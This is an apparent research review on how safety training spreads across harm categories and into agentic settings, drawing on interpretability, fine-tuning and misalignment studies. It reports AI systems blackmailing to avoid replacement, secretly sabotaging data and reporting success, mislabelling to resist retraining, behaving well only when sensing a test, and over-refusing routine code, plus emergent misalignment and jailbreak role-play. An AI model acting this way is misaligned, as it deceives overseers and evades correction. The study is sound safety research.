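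Suppressing a direction gave less uniform results. On a pooled test, suppressing the general safety direction reversed between 1.8% and 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model, while suppressing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same work, where suppressing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse.

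The example at the start of this discussion shows why a mixture might work better. The average of (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) is (3, 2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.82 with each. A third harm, which shares only the general number and has its own specific feature, has a cosine of 0.36 with harassment alone, 0.44 with the two-category average and 0.55 with an average of ten such categories. Mixing categories dilutes the features specific to each one, so variety should help safety spread to unseen harms, though with diminishing returns. Joad and colleagues changed activations in finished models, so their results don't test whether training works this way.

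Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found more selective effects in Gemma 2 9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Suppressing features tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing features tied to self-reference cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. They consider the 2024 direction a mixture of such components. Each figure comes from only 10 to 20 requests. Questions about a system prompt also aren't a harm category, so two harms might be much harder to separate.

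### What remains when general harm is removed

Park and colleagues looked for directions distinctive to each of 11 harm categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation was paired with one about heirloom tomatoes. This pairing makes the directions less likely to reflect only topic or sentence structure.

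They computed a direction v for each category and a general harm direction from pairs in all 11. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

category residual = v - (v · g) × g

where g is the general direction scaled to length 1. If v is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the residual is (0, 4). It is orthogonal to general harm by construction.

If a residual contained only the topic, adding it to the activations for a harmless instruction shouldn't make the instruction seem harmful. The researchers tested this by asking each model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer yes much more often. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The categories ranked in nearly the same order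 in all three models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

Safety training on other harms might therefore spread to fraud more easily than to adult content, because the general direction seems to hold nearly all the harm signal for fraud. The experiment doesn't test this. The general direction was also built from examples of every category, so it might capture less of a category that was held out.

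The effects on refusal were less consistent across models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence made the model 60.6 percentage points more likely to call a harmless instruction harmful, but the model refused only 1.0% of these instructions. The illegal-activity residual raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and led the model to refuse 7.1%. A category's residual can therefore strongly affect whether a model judges an instruction harmful without much affecting whether it refuses.

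### Signals that start apart and merge later

A residual that is orthogonal to the general harm direction in one layer can still move activations towards that direction in later layers. Park and colleagues tested this by adding each residual at a single layer and measuring the later activations. Most residuals had this effect, and more strongly than random orthogonal directions did. The effect usually peaked when they added the residual in the middle or later layers. A low cosine between two categories in one layer therefore doesn't show that the two stay separate all the way to the model's answer.

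Representations of single harmful words also go from mostly separate to mostly shared. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) added harmful words to requests and compared the activations with those for neutral words, such as "garden" in place of "bomb". At the position of the added word, 70% to 88% of the difference in activations was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted whether the model would refuse. Just before the answer, the part common to all the harmful words was twice as large as the word-specific part, and the difference predicted changes in refusal much better.

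*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes how the harmfulness of whole requests builds up through a model's layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests had almost no component along the harm direction in roughly the first eight layers, but this component grew steadily through the middle layers. The pattern held across harm categories and four model families.

Features for particular topics may contribute to this shared signal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces the refusal direction back to earlier layers. For a prompt about hugging, a feature for sexual content influenced refusal the most.

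If features for specific harms activate a shared feature, which then influences refusal, safety training could strengthen either connection. Strengthening the one from the shared feature to refusal would affect every harm that activates the shared feature, while strengthening only the one from harassment to the shared feature would have little effect on cybercrime refusals. None of these studies shows which connection changes when a helpful-only model trains on one category of harm.

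### A shared mechanism for producing harmful answers

The weight-deletion experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* suggests that models also use some of the same weights to write different kinds of harmful answers. The researchers estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, then deleted the most important ones, except those that ordinary tasks needed. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion).

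Deleting the weights identified using malware examples substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even with overlapping examples screened out. Almost every pair of categories gave a similar result.

The sets of weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped substantially, but neither set hardly overlapped with the one for trivia questions. Deleting random weights of similar size and number had almost no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. The method couldn't isolate every ability, since targeting factual recall also reduced the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

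The deleted weights were important for producing harmful text but not for understanding it. Once the researchers bypassed the models' refusals, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Refusal depended on largely different weights. Removing the deleted weights also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which seems to have another source.

Safety training on one harm might spread to others through this shared mechanism if the training weakened the mechanism itself. If the training only taught the model to refuse, the model would still be able to write harmful answers, and refusal might not spread to other harms even though they share that ability.

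Safety training may also create much of this separation between harmful and ordinary abilities. In the version of Olmo 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, the deletions reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse. They impaired harmful answers beyond that only in versions from preference training onwards. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation when refusals were disabled. Del Pinal and colleagues started from a helpful-only version of Mistral 7B, and safety spread widely in their models. A compact mechanism that exists only after safety training can't explain why that training spread.

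### Whether safety regions coincide

A "safety region" is a set of weights that a method identifies as important for safe behaviour. If safety depended on one fixed region, examples of any harm should lead to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods for finding such regions, which select individual weights, rows or columns of weights, whole layers, or weights in a LoRA add-on. They measured the overlap as

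number of weights in every region / number of weights in at least one region

Two regions of 100 weights that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

They first applied the methods to ten datasets that each covered many harms. For the two methods that select individual weights or rows and columns, the overlap across all ten regions was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after they removed weights that ordinary tasks also used. The regions from the LoRA method overlapped less, at 0.09 or below after the same correction. They couldn't reproduce the layer method's results.

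These overlaps are low for something meant to be a fixed part of the model, but far above chance. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an expected overlap of about 0.005, and ten would have practically none. The ten-region overlap is also a strict measure, since a weight counts only if it appears in all ten regions. Even datasets drawn from the same source didn't give identical regions, so part of the mismatch comes from the choice of examples and not from differences between harms.

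Li and colleagues then used datasets that each covered a single harm. For the methods that select individual weights, harms with more similar requests had more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28 for the method that selects rows and columns. One test of individual weights covered five harms, including drugs and human trafficking. These form ten pairs, but each harm appears in four of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than ten independent comparisons would.

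This need not contradict the shared mechanism for harmful answers, because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues looked for weights behind safe behaviour, mostly refusals, whereas the deletion experiment targeted weights behind harmful answers. Partial overlap can also produce a large shared effect if the common weights matter most. The deletion experiment tested for a shared effect directly by measuring behaviour across categories, while Li and colleagues compared only the sets of weights for single harms. Their results still make it risky to assume that protecting the weights found from harassment examples would preserve safety on every kind of harm.

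### Harm directions through Olmo's training

The studies of finished models can't show whether harms shared a representation before safety training or came to share one because developers trained on many harms together. Maruyama and Pace's work helps because they tracked directions across 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B for seven categories of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence.

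The directions stayed distinct throughout training. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster, discrimination and hate speech were further out, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply in the first few thousand steps of pretraining and then stayed broadly stable. The similarities between pairs of categories settled later, by about step 100,000. The largest single shift in the directions came with supervised fine-tuning, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm.

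This suggests that much of the common structure exists before safety training begins. Directions taken from late in pretraining could also steer the finished model somewhat, although those taken after fine-tuning worked much better. Safety training may therefore connect refusal to something the model has already learned.

But some of the arrangement was visible in the untrained model, where it can only reflect wording or sentence structure. All seven directions were also computed using harmless requests from Alpaca, and any difference in style between Alpaca and the harmful dataset would make the directions look more alike.

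In the only direct test of privacy covered earlier, Zong and colleagues' image model refused every harmful privacy image after safety training without privacy examples, although privacy's distance from the other harms might suggest that training would spread to it poorly. That model differed from Olmo in many ways and may have refused too much, so the result doesn't rule out a link between distance and spread. But it does show why developers need to check a map of harm directions against measured spread.

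### Changing a model with one category

Most of this evidence comes from changing the activations or weights of finished models, rather than training them on one category of harm. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) came closer to testing spread in *C-ΔΘ*. In models that already had safety training, they used examples from one of five categories (crime, hate, health, legal or sexual) to find the parts of the network most involved in refusing. They then trained only those parts, usually less than 5% of the weights, to strengthen refusal.

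The parts they found were substantially the same across categories, and an edit based only on crime had broad effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised refusals of harmful crime requests from 42.2% to 83.6%. The model's safety scores also rose on three wider tests:

| Test | Before | After the crime edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 84.5% | 100% |
| WildJailbreak | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| SORRY-Bench | 75.0% | 95.2% |

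The share of harmless requests refused rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so general over-refusal is an unlikely explanation, although these requests may not have been the best test for it. Kasliwal and colleagues call the edits selective because they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and edits can do that while still spreading refusal from one harm to another.

The wider tests include crime, so some of the improvement probably came directly from training on crime. The original Llama had also been trained on many harms, and the crime examples may have strengthened refusals it had already learned for the others. Repeating the edit on a helpful-only model and reporting the harm rate for each category would show how much of the improvement spread from crime to other harms.

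## What the training examples teach

Two sets of examples about the same harm can teach a model different things. Refusals of harassment requests with fixed wording might teach it only to recognise harassment. Refusals that explain how harassment hurts people might teach it to consider who could get hurt, which also matters for fraud. Both sets belong in the harassment row of a transfer matrix, but they could give very different numbers.

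The most useful experiments change the content of the examples and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible. Most measure a model's own conduct, such as whether it blackmails someone, rather than its answers to harmful requests. These therefore give no recovered shares for harm categories, but they show whether good behaviour spreads to situations the examples didn't contain.

### An opportunity for blackmail

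The usual test comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic report on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its first experiments put Claude Sonnet 3.6 in control of a computer. In a typical scenario, the agent handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that the company is about to replace it. In one version, someone named Kyle is going to wipe the system, and the emails show that he is having an affair. The agent can accept the decision, object openly, or threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Nobody asks it to do anything harmful, so a habit of refusing harmful requests doesn't help.

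*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) averages results across three such scenarios, which give the agent a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the work used Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, so its pretraining data could not have included that publication. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

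### Good actions and the reasons for them

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations very similar to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved well and fine-tuned on those. This reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%.

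They then gave the model an instruction while it wrote its answers and removed the instruction before training. The best version told the model to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the transcripts in which the agent behaved well, but the agent was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. One agent, for example, reasoned that changing performance data would be falsifying records, called the company's performance measure unfair, and decided to object through proper channels. Without the instruction, an agent in a similar position wrote mostly about its goals and its rival's failures before declining to commit sabotage. Training on the answers with more ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%.

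| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The number of examples probably doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the comparisons. But they didn't equalise the length of the transcripts, and answers with ethical reasoning may well be longer. Besides changing whether the model gave reasons, the added instruction favoured deference to humans, which is close to what the test rewards, so the model may simply have learned to defer.

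### Advice that spread to actions

The last dataset in the table looks much less like the test. In its examples, the user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice in an ordinary chat. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

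Three million tokens of this advice reduced harmful actions as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The broader result matters because training on scenarios close to a test can improve the test score without improving much else. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so some of its good conduct seems to have depended on recognising the test.

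The quality of the advice accounted for most of the improvement. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. It then reread the answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. When they skipped a similar step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Training on two datasets with the same questions can therefore spread very differently to new kinds of harm.

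### Why safety training on chat missed agents

Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the model's blackmail: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, some other part of training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation and suggest that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in dramatic stories, many of which are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

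In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, and a different name weakened that connection.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Better safety data reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't establish what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of their new data. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the result can't rule out that training on coding or other skills worsens alignment.

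They also tested the gap more directly by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to safety training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the blackmail test and related tests, though the effect was small but statistically significant. Because they changed the tools and the background instructions together, it isn't clear which one helped.

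Finished models from several developers have a similar gap between words and actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for things that each field's rules forbid. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in their written answer. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. The researchers describe the refusal and the action as simultaneous, but they scored the text that came after the last tool call, so in some cases the model may have fetched private records and then declined to share them, which is still a failure but a less serious one. The study tested only finished models, so it can't tie the gap to any training set.

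Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closest to replicating the advice result. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn chats similar to Anthropic's advice examples, then tested it in four quite different situations. Two involved acting with tools, and two were long conversations, including one with a simulated therapy client who had delusions. The model improved on all four, though only mildly on some.

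Their early attempts also showed that a loss of ability can be mistaken for safety. The training chats contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools. A model that can't operate a tool also can't do harm with it, and may even invent an excuse that reads like a refusal. This is the agent equivalent of over-refusal, and experiments on whether safety training spreads from chat to agents need to check for it. Mixing in ordinary training data reduced the problem.

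### What still fails in agents

Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which took none of the harmful options in the original scenarios. Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in models from six developers, including Anthropic. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, the founder of a failing startup has an agent tidy up the company's records, which show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. DeepSeek V4 altered the records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in eight and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. This kind of failure most resembles ordinary harmful requests. The models often seemed to miss the harm because each step looked like office work.

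In the other cases, the model saw an ethical problem and acted on it without authorisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on a model's ability to report on itself, secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, and reported success. It made secret changes like this in 11 of its 20 runs. No Claude model did so, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee reveal a safety problem outside the company after management had told the model to stop.

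The clearest evidence on motive comes from a simpler task, in which a model labels transcripts by whether another AI followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt included a warning that this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the warning was about the other label, Opus 4.8 was wrong 3.3% of the time.

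Teaching a model ethical reasons may therefore spread moral concern further than it spreads restraint, but Lynch and colleagues didn't compare models with and without such training. They also built the labelling task from refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and refined the scenarios against particular models. The failure rates are evidence that the failures recur, but these design choices make them an unfair basis for ranking developers.

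### Same fine-tuning, different values

The text a model was trained on before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using chats that contained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They chose these preferences because more than one value could explain them. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no deeper reason.

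Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, fresh from pretraining, trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. This pattern held on average over four training runs. Models that trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

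A forecast based only on the fine-tuning chats would predict the same spread for both copies and be wrong about at least one, because the same chats can teach different models different things.

For a more serious test, the researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about it, then on ordinary single-turn chats that followed it, and gave them scenarios like the blackmail test. The comparison models skipped the documents and trained on chats that included written reasoning:

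| Harmful actions | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The scenarios involve tools and long emails, which the chats did not, but their topic isn't new to the model because the specification addresses the motive they provoke. The experiment shows that safety training can spread from discussion and chat to action, but it provides little evidence about whether it spreads to a harm that the documents leave out.

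Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning chats to match the others, although this comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With up to 80,000 chats that included written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. The documents may therefore help most when examples are scarce.

### Are the reasons responsible?

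Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching why an action is right can work better than demonstrating the action. Several simpler explanations could also account for results like theirs.

One dataset may teach more than another simply because it is larger. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to consider animal welfare, using either documents or questions with answers. The model trained on documents scored 77% on the paper's test of moral reasoning, against 40% for the one trained on questions and answers. But the first model trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million tokens of answers used for the second. The advantage also disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Quantity can't explain Anthropic's advice result, though, because the advice dataset was the smallest.

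Li and colleagues tested whether length or detail could also explain the effect by writing three specifications around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many narrower rules until it was as long as the version with explanations. They kept the amount of training equal. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, so more detailed guidance helps even without reasons. The explanations helped more with one failure, in which the model twists a safety rule to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5 this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules. In Qwen3 it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with narrower rules.

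Making the reasoning in training examples longer does not always help, at least when the goal is skill rather than safety. Pihulski, Langner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on Polish examples of written reasoning. High-quality reasoning worked better than longer reasoning of similar quality, and better than poor reasoning of similar length.

Variety in the training examples is harder to rule out as an explanation. The advice examples drew on many parts of Claude's constitution, while the test-like scenarios all shared one structure. This might explain why training on advice did better on the broad assessment, and it fits the theory that a new task needs features that at least one training task has used. But variety in the questions can't explain why the rate was 19% without the rewritten answers and about 1% with them, since the questions were the same.

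That comparison is the best evidence that the content of the answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons they give. The first drafts already followed an instruction to respect the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice, or both. A cleaner experiment would keep the rewritten advice but replace the reasons with neutral text of the same length. If the model then did much worse, the reasons would explain the improvement.

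OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports a clear negative result. One model trained on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts about AIs that choose to behave well, including why they avoided the alternative. A second model trained on texts about AIs that behave badly, and a third trained on neither kind of text. All three models, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini, then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

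On multiple-choice questions close to the texts, the models ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the models trained on good and bad texts mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agent tests, all three had about the same average score, though the model trained on good texts did best on blackmail and the one trained on bad texts did best on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour, whether the example is good or bad, might make the topic more prominent to the model and help it learn good behaviour later.

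Anthropic's documents did better than OpenAI's. A large set about Claude's constitution, with many stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The results might differ because Anthropic's reinforcement learning taught harmlessness, whereas OpenAI trained only on skills. The texts also differed, and Anthropic added chats after the documents. Evidently, giving reasons in the training text is not enough on its own.

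### Right in one setting, wrong in another

Fine-tuning a model only on good examples can also make it misbehave in other contexts. Advice to keep research data so that others can check the results is sound, but following the same advice with the private data of an app's users may be a serious breach of privacy. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on the first kind of advice can lead a model to give the second.

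One study built three pairs of settings, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. In the first pair, the models learned from farming examples in which choosing animals by sex is normal, then answered questions about fairness between men and women. The second pair used data sharing and privacy. The third used factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and questions about human safety. The study fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

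Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% before training to between 29.2% and 51.1% after it. On privacy, they rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. For Llama 3 8B, the full set of results forms a small transfer matrix of misbehaviour:

| Fine-tuning examples | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4% | 2.2% | 20.9% |
| Selecting animals by sex | 51.1% | 7.6% | 11.7% |
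| Sharing data where it is proper | 3.4% | 28.2% | 10.4% |
| Describing dangerous acts | 0.9% | 7.3% | 27.2% |

The damage occurs mostly in the matching pairs, and some training even improved answers about physical safety. Scores on general alignment tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would miss the problem.

Adding ordinary safety data didn't reliably help. Bakman and colleagues mixed in up to 4,000 safe answers from a dataset that covers 19 kinds of harm, and misalignment on the privacy questions stayed high. Adding 50 good examples about privacy brought it back to its starting level. This fix shows that one model can handle both settings correctly, so λ, the theoretical error of the best single rule, must be small here, and the misalignment arose because the model had learned a cruder rule.

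The misalignment seems to spread because the model represents the two settings similarly. The questions in each pair have a similar structure, and they produced activations nearly as similar as those from two questions in the same training set. When the researchers reduced this similarity during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most cases, though the models also learned the training examples somewhat less well. Shared wording also contributed, but substantially rewording the privacy questions only partly reduced the effect.

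These conditions are close to worst-case, because a language model wrote each training example together with a test question where the same behaviour would be wrong, and another pass made the questions harder. To see if ordinary data could have the same effect, the researchers picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, that ask the model to choose between options. One asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. The test questions had the same form, such as which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, with the applicants described by age, disability or religion. Training on the selected examples produced more unfair answers than training on 391 random ones from Dolly.

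### Patterns nobody meant to teach

Models can also learn features of a dataset that have nothing to do with its purpose. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each with its own patterns of wording and format. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours to such patterns in the Tülu 3 dataset. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model trained on Tülu 3 sometimes answers a formally worded question with code that nobody requested.

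A very small number of training examples can change how a model responds to claims they didn't cover. About 250 of Tülu 3's 940,000 fine-tuning examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing some of them, or adding questions about true inventions with correct answers, made the models reject fewer true claims, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

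Refusals can depend on similar incidental details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request because the function names included "invoice" and "voucher", which it treated as signs of financial crime. Murray and colleagues found this with an automated search for failures, so the example doesn't show how often such refusals happen. But many of the failures they found persisted when they reworded the prompts. These cues resemble the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues studied.

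An accidental feature of the training examples can also stop spread. In an artificial experiment, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* presents the same questions with two different formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on questions with one tag reduced performance with the other tag to zero. If every harassment example in a safety dataset had one format and every test request another, training might spread poorly because of the format rather than the kind of harm.

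Sometimes a model learns a pattern that can't be seen in any single example. Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example looked sensible, but so many ended in a question that the model began asking for clarification about "What is 1+1?" The team later filtered out examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, and the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The model's safety score for confirming users' delusions stayed about the same, so the habit did not show up in that score.

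## Why narrow harmful training has broad effects

A model can learn something much broader than any of its training examples. Gemini's habit of asking for clarification is a mild case. A more serious one is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts misbehaving on unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. It is the best-studied case of narrow training spreading, though it involves the spread of harmful behavior rather than safe behavior.

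### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a press summary of the paper. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

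Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | About 20% |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | None |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | None |

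The secure dataset shows that training on code doesn't cause the effect by itself. The educational dataset is more revealing because it has the same answers as the insecure dataset and differs only in the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that these examples imply no bad intent, since a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher. It is harder to find an innocent reason for adding a security flaw to someone's program without telling them.

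As a made-up example, suppose the odds are 1 to 99 that a model is playing a malicious assistant rather than a helpful one. A malicious assistant would hide a security hole in 50% of its programs, and a helpful one would leave a hole in 5%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so after three insecure programs they are 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Models don't do this calculation, but fine-tuning favours any change that makes the training answers more probable, and a shift towards malice does that only when the user didn't ask for insecure code.

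The educational framing may hide the effect instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and added a note to the test questions about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The model trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the note was added. The model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers to the questions with the note were misaligned, so the result depends on the model.

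Safe answers imply reasons too, as the refusals written under different constitutions did, and some reasons apply to more harms than others.

The 20% figure probably overstates how often these models misbehave. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting answers. On their 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. But the rate on the eight questions rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

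### A character learned in pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on wrong answers in many fields can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code does. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

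To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. The search had four steps:

1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the 1,000 features that look most promising and add each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, to see which make it misaligned.
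3. Subtract the directions of the strongest ones from the misaligned models, to see whether their behaviour improves.
4. Read the pretraining passages that activate each remaining feature most.

Ten features caused misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on prompts meant to defeat safety training by giving the model a role to play. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

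These features suggest an explanation. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Such a character is more likely than a careful assistant to give bad medical advice, so when the model is trained on that advice, making the character more active lowers the loss. The character also has views on politics, money and people, so the model acquires those too.

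Reinforcement learning experiments provide some of the best support for this account. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on its own answers and gave higher scores to inaccurate ones. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the details of an evil character could hardly have come from the training signal. The model became misaligned anyway, which suggests that it had already learned something about such a character. A version trained this way sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

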